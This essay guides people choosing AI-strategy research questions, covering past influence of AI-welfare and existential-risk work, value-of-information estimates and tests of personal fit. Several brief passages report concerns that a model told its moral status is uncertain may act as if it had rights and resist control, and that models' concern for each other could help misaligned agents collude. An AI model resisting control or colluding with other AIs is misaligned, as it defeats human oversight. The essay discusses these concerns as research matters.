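80,000 Hours says that this kind of research has a track record of influence. Its examples include AI welfare, which has had more influence than most strange ideas. In 2006 Bostrom wrote about what happens to conscious experience when a computer runs the same program several times. In September 2024 Anthropic hired Kyle Fish as its first full-time employee working on AI welfare.

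According to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*, Fish had co-founded Eleos AI, a research group on AI sentience, earlier that year. He had also worked on a report that described a "realistic possibility" of conscious AI in the near future. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) announced a research programme on the subject, and the company later let its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic bans ‘cruel’ behaviour against its Claude AI* reports that in October 2026 the company banned users from sustained and needless cruelty to its models. Anthropic has also interviewed a Claude model before retiring it. According to the online post *The AI welfare movement’s uncertainty principle*, which is sceptical of the whole subject, the company adopted two suggestions from the interview, including help for users attached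 to a retired model.

The research changed what Anthropic does, but Anthropic was not a hostile audience. It had paid for some of the early work behind the report and then hired one of the people who wrote it. A researcher who has no contacts in a defence ministry should expect to work much longer to influence it.

Ord's work with the United Nations is harder to judge. He published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in March 2020, and later advised the Secretary-General's office. He also wrote seven pages for the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted him as saying he wanted to start a conversation connecting existential risk with human development.

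In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General published the report *Our Common Agenda*. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (Moorhouse and Balwit, 2021) lists the report's proposals, such as a "Futures Lab" and a special envoy for future generations. 80,000 Hours notes that these proposals fit many of Ord's ideas.

However, in Devex's *In short, longtermism has arrived*, UN officials say that the organisation was thinking this way long before anyone talked about longtermism. The preamble to its charter promises to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". World leaders had also asked for a report on the UN's future at its 75th anniversary in 2020, so the Secretary-General would have written one anyway. A historian could learn how much Ord mattered by asking the drafters which proposals they had planned before they met him. Even if they credited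 him with all of the proposals, governments would still have been free to ignore them.

Sandberg's history of the Future of Humanity Institute covers many more cases. During the Covid pandemic, the institute's researchers helped estimate how well different government measures worked. The resulting paper became one of the ten most widely referenced in the journal *Science*'s history. Officials urgently needed the answer, and the researchers could compare places that had tried different measures.

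The institute's early work on human enhancement is a less encouraging example. It led to many widely cited papers and several standard reference books, so a researcher judging it by citations would have considered it a great success. But by about 2010, the likely effects of enhancement looked minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes, and philosophers had settled into fixed positions, so the institute moved on to other questions.

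### Why influence can mislead

Most of the people who vouch for this record have a stake in it. 80,000 Hours encourages suitable people to enter the field, and Sandberg spent many years at the institute he describes. He admits that his list of topics may look like claiming credit, and says that other people often did most of the work of building a field. His section on the institute's failures covers university politics, clumsy communication with other departments and an informal structure that did not suit a larger staff, but not research that reached the wrong conclusion.

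A list of projects that weren't selected for their success would help. The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Someone could trace what happened to each of them and interview the people they might have influenced. Learning that two of the 40 had changed an important decision would be more useful to a newcomer than hearing about ten famous successes with no count of the failures. Researchers rarely report disappointing results, but Muehlhauser has admitted that he and others tried to produce strategic clarity without clear success.

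Research may also change a decision for the worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this has happened with AI welfare. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) objects to the document that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, because it tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain. He expects a system trained this way to act as though it had rights, which could make it impossible to control. Suleyman competes with Anthropic, and he is much surer that AI is not conscious than the evidence allows. But his worry about control doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

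People who take AI welfare seriously also have complaints. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thinks Anthropic's efforts probably went wrong with one of its models. The model answered questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it how to answer them, so its answers became poor evidence about anything other than its training. Anthropic says there is no scientific consensus even on how to approach these questions. So a company could adopt a researcher's idea before anyone can tell whether it is right.

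The worst example that 80,000 Hours gives is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which Paul Ehrlich predicted imminent global famine. Several governments acted on such fears. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, electricity, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy. The famine Ehrlich predicted did not come. A vivid account of a coming disaster can lead governments to act whether or not it is true, so a researcher should also ask what would happen if people believed the answer and it was wrong.

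### From a vague interest to a question

Most people begin with a subject that interests them, such as AI and democracy, which is far too broad to study. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, Vaintrob and her co-authors offer some prompts that they used to find better questions:

- What might people decide soon, and get badly wrong because they were confused?
- Imagine that an intelligence explosion began a year ago and has gone terribly. What would you want to have understood beforehand?
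- Interview yourself as if you were a customer. Which gaps in your understanding do you keep running into?
- Where do people you trust disagree strongly, and where do they seem to be mistaken?
- Suppose there are adults in the room. What have they worked out, and what do they not bother to study?

Prompts like these produce many candidate questions, so the next step is to discard most of them. The procedure below uses the example of a researcher who worries that AI will weaken the checks on government.

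1. Name a decision and the person who will take it. A justice minister might decide within two years whether AI should replace the junior prosecutors who review police files.
2. Ask which answers would change the decision. If junior prosecutors in several countries had stopped political trials by refusing to take part, the minister might keep some of them. If only senior prosecutors had ever refused, she might not. If she would replace them whatever the evidence showed, the researcher should look for another decision or another person.
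3. Find out who is already working on it. Legal historians may know far more about prosecutors than anyone in AI strategy does. It is also worth asking whether anybody tried the question and gave up, since they may not have published anything.
4. Estimate how much progress is realistic. The researcher can write a one-page version of the best result she could hope for, with invented findings, and show it to one of the minister's advisers. If the adviser wouldn't change his advice because of it, she has saved herself a year.
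5. Check the timing. A report that arrives after the minister has decided is useless to her, and a decision that is ten years away may be one to leave to researchers with better AI.
6. Consider personal fit. This project would suit someone who reads several languages and likes archives.

The second and fourth steps do the most to rule out bad questions, but people eager to start reading can easily skip them.

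Muehlhauser and Karnofsky disagree somewhat about how broad the final question should be. Muehlhauser suggests that newcomers take a narrow question from someone more experienced, even if they don't fully see why it matters, so that at least one person already wants the answer. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky agrees that small pieces are good practice, but he sees more value in tackling the most important question directly. His example is Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. It treated many important details briefly or badly, and other people then wrote whole reports on them. A beginner will probably learn more from a narrow question, because she can find out much more easily whether her answer is right.

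### What an answer is worth

The value of a study to a decision-maker can be written as

(chance that the study reverses the decision) × (gain from the reversal)

For example, Karnofsky describes how funders could persuade developers to coordinate if alignment is hard, or speed up the most careful developers if it is easy. Suppose a funder has $100 million, can afford only one of these plans, and thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is hard. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each plan would cut from the risk of catastrophe.

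| Plan | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade developers to coordinate | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Speed up careful developers | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

Without more research, the funder would choose coordination. Now suppose that a study has a 20% chance of finding good evidence that alignment is easy, which would cut the funder's estimate that it is hard from 60% to 20%. Coordination would then be worth 0.28 points and speeding up careful developers 0.54, so the funder would change plans and gain 0.26. The study is worth

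0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052 points

If the study doesn't find this evidence, the funder raises its estimate slightly, to 70%, and keeps its original plan. That result has no value for this funder, though it might matter to one who was leaning the other way.

The $100 million reduces risk by 0.64 points, so at the same rate a reduction of 0.052 points is worth about $8 million. A $400,000 study would be worth funding even if it had only a 1% chance of reversing the choice. A small amount of research can therefore be worth much more than it costs when a lot of money depends on the result.

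But the 20% has to include the chance that the funder reads the study, believes it and can still act on it. If the evidence exists but the funder has only a one in four chance of responding to it, the value falls to about $2 million, and it falls to zero if the funder has already signed the grants.

Trusting a study too much can also do harm. Suppose the evidence was weaker than it looked, and the funder should have lowered its estimate only to 50%. Coordination would still have been the better plan, with 0.55 points against 0.15 for the other plan. By changing plans, the funder would have lost 0.40 points, more than the 0.26 it thought it was gaining. A researcher can reduce this danger by stating plainly how much the evidence should change someone's mind.

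### Scoring three questions

The same reasoning can help a researcher choose between questions. The example here compares three from earlier sections: which checks and balances depend on human labour, how countries could verify a pause in AI development, and how people should treat digital minds. Each question's score is the product of the gain if research changes the decision, the chance that one person's year of work changes it, and the chance that people have to decide before AI can do most of the research. All the inputs are illustrative, and the gains are on a scale where the largest is 100.

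| Question | Gain if the decision changes | Chance that a year's work changes it | Chance that the decision comes early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that depend on human labour | 40 | 2% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Verifying a pause | 80 | 1% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Treatment of digital minds | 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.20 |

The question about checks and balances comes first, even though it offers the smallest gain. Political scientists and lawyers already have much of the evidence, and governments are beginning to use AI in the relevant jobs. Digital minds come last, mainly because people may be able to postpone most of the hard decisions. Vaintrob and her co-authors take roughly this view.

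However, some decisions about digital minds are coming early. Developers are already choosing what to teach their models about their own moral status, and Suleyman argues that people need to agree on norms for this before the practice becomes established. Someone who agreed with him about the timing, even while rejecting everything else he says, might raise the chance of an early decision from 20% to 70%. The score for digital minds would then be

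100 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.70

and the question would move from last place to first. It would overtake checks and balances at any probability above 64%.

The change would also affect what the researcher should study. The higher score applies to decisions that people will make soon, such as what a developer should tell a model about itself. A general theory of the rights of digital minds should still get the lower score.

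A low estimate for progress on digital minds seems fair. In *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*, Mowshowitz reviewed about a year of argument and concluded that there had been little progress. More practical research is possible, though. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five leading models act as if they care about each other's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most, for example by supporting another AI agent that expressed distress. Cassel and her colleagues note that such concern could help agents cooperate usefully, but could also make misaligned agents more likely to work together. A developer could use results like these without first deciding whether the models can suffer.

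Personal fit can matter as much as timing. An engineer who has spent ten years on computer chip security might be three times as likely as other people to make progress on verifying a pause. Her score for that question would be 1.44, more than twice that of any other question in the table. She should probably ignore the general ranking and work on verification.

Nobody should take such scores literally, since any input could be wrong by a factor of ten. They are most useful for finding which guess the choice depends on. Here it is the timing of decisions about digital minds, so the researcher could spend a few days asking developers and legislators what they expect to decide, and when, before she commits a year to the question.

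### Testing fit in stages

Karnofsky thinks these questions are extraordinarily hard, and that the vast majority of people are not suited to them. But he thinks it is fairly easy to find out. He describes a test in stages, with a reason to stop at each one:

| Stage | What to try | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine it | Picture a free day tomorrow, with the basic reading already done | You can't imagine what you would do |
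| Read | Learn just enough to start thinking and writing about the question | You hate it, or the reading grows and you never feel ready |
| One day | Do at least two hours of solid, focused work | You can't manage it, even after a couple more tries |
| Four weeks | Do about 60 hours of focused work | You fall short, or don't feel that you are getting anywhere |
| Several months | Draft an argument for one useful point | Other people's feedback suggests that you should |

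The 60 hours come from three focused hours a day, five days a week, for four weeks. Karnofsky considers four focused hours a pretty good day for a beginner. The hours don't have to be regular. Someone who did four hours a week for three weeks and then seven hours a day for a week would also pass. He expects most people to stop during the first three stages, none of which requires them to leave a job.

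80,000 Hours suggests a project of 10 or 20 hours, which would fit well between the single day and the four weeks. A project that short probably won't produce a great insight, but it gives someone a feel for the work and might become a blog post.

Few people seem to have gone much further. A grantmaker replied to Karnofsky that he had met many people who supported the idea of others doing this work, but not many who had put substantial effort into it themselves. One reader did take up a question from the list, about which kinds of alignment research are especially useful. He narrowed it to whether interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is especially useful, and published his first two posts on it.

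One weakness of the test is that people mostly judge their own progress during the first four stages, and in a subject with so little feedback it is easy to feel productive while being wrong. A simple remedy is to show a page of work to a sceptical reader after the first good day and ask for the biggest mistake in it. If someone finds that unbearable, it is also some evidence that the work doesn't suit them.

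### Known questions and undiscovered ones

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, would rather search for *Cause X*, a cause more important than any they now prioritise. Karnofsky can't rule out that this search is the best use of a brilliant person's time, but he thinks working on the known questions is probably better.

One of Karnofsky's reasons is historical. *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's argument for putting existential risk first, appeared in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that he knew of no equally revolutionary idea from the previous decade, even though the people who had found the early ones were still around to find more. He suspects they found the easiest ideas first.

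Karnofsky also thinks that most newly discovered problems would still give us reason to work on AI. If someone proved that electrons can suffer, the best response might still be to prevent an AI takeover, so that a wiser civilisation with better technology could deal with the problem. He compares this to escaping from a life-threatening situation, where survival is probably the right aim whatever you might later learn about how to live. A person who works hard on a known question may also come across a new one.

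The opposing case is quite strong. 80,000 Hours thinks it's unrealistic to assume that people have already identified every important issue. Sandberg writes that much of the Future of Humanity Institute's strategic work was an attempt to find new crucial considerations, any one of which could show that a whole field was pushing in the wrong direction. He also recalls that people once sneered at many of the institute's topics, which became respectable only years later. A revolutionary idea from 2018 might still have looked silly in 2022, in which case Karnofsky would not have counted it.

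A more awkward problem is that anyone following a procedure that starts with a decision would have rejected Bostrom's 2006 paper on copied minds, because nobody was about to decide anything on the subject. A company first hired somebody to work on AI welfare 18 years later. Vaintrob and her co-authors recognise the appeal of following curiosity when everyone is so uncertain, and don't want everybody to stop doing so.

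But 18 years is a long time to wait if AI may transform research within five. A new idea can now help only if people understand it much faster than they understood that one, or if it still matters after AI can do the research itself. Most people would do better to choose a known question that bears on a decision due soon. Searching for new questions makes most sense for a few people with a record of good, strange ideas, and for others on an occasional free day.

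### Skills and jobs

According to 80,000 Hours, a good researcher in this field has "research taste", the ability to notice which questions matter. She can take on a messy problem and reach a reasonable view using whatever methods suit it. She writes well, understands AI, and can work for months with little guidance and no clear sign of whether she is right. It also helps if she is curious, analytical and willing to change her mind. Skill in statistics or forecasting helps with some questions but is not essential, and only academic posts require a doctorate.

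Bostrom looked for similar people when he started his institute. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he says he wanted "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where there was no clear method yet. Karnofsky also wants a rarer kind of person, someone who could easily build their own worldview but chooses to work on someone else's question because it matters more. His example is Nate Soares, who gave up a ten-year quest to redesign government to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

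It is hard to tell in advance who will be good at this research. The Future of Humanity Institute gave people contracts of two or three years so it could take chances on them, and offered an extension to only about 30%. Some of the others may have been good researchers who wanted to do something else, but at that rate even a successful applicant should probably have a second plan.

There are also very few jobs. The organisations are small and, according to 80,000 Hours, very selective. People can work alone or at a university, but 80,000 Hours thinks this is usually less effective because they get less feedback and have fewer ways to reach decision-makers. It recommends research fellowships as a way in, including one run with Forethought through the training programme MATS. It also suggests working first on AI governance or technical safety, where the questions are more concrete and mistakes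 show up sooner.

Muehlhauser goes further and sees a good case for spending years building credibility in a government or an AI company, to be useful during what he calls "AI crunch time". In 2021 he guessed that this period of decisive choices would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. If it has already begun, building credibility could take until the important decisions are over. One reply to Karnofsky's post suggests that talking to people inside institutions is a quicker way to learn how they work, since each further year of experience adds less than the one before.
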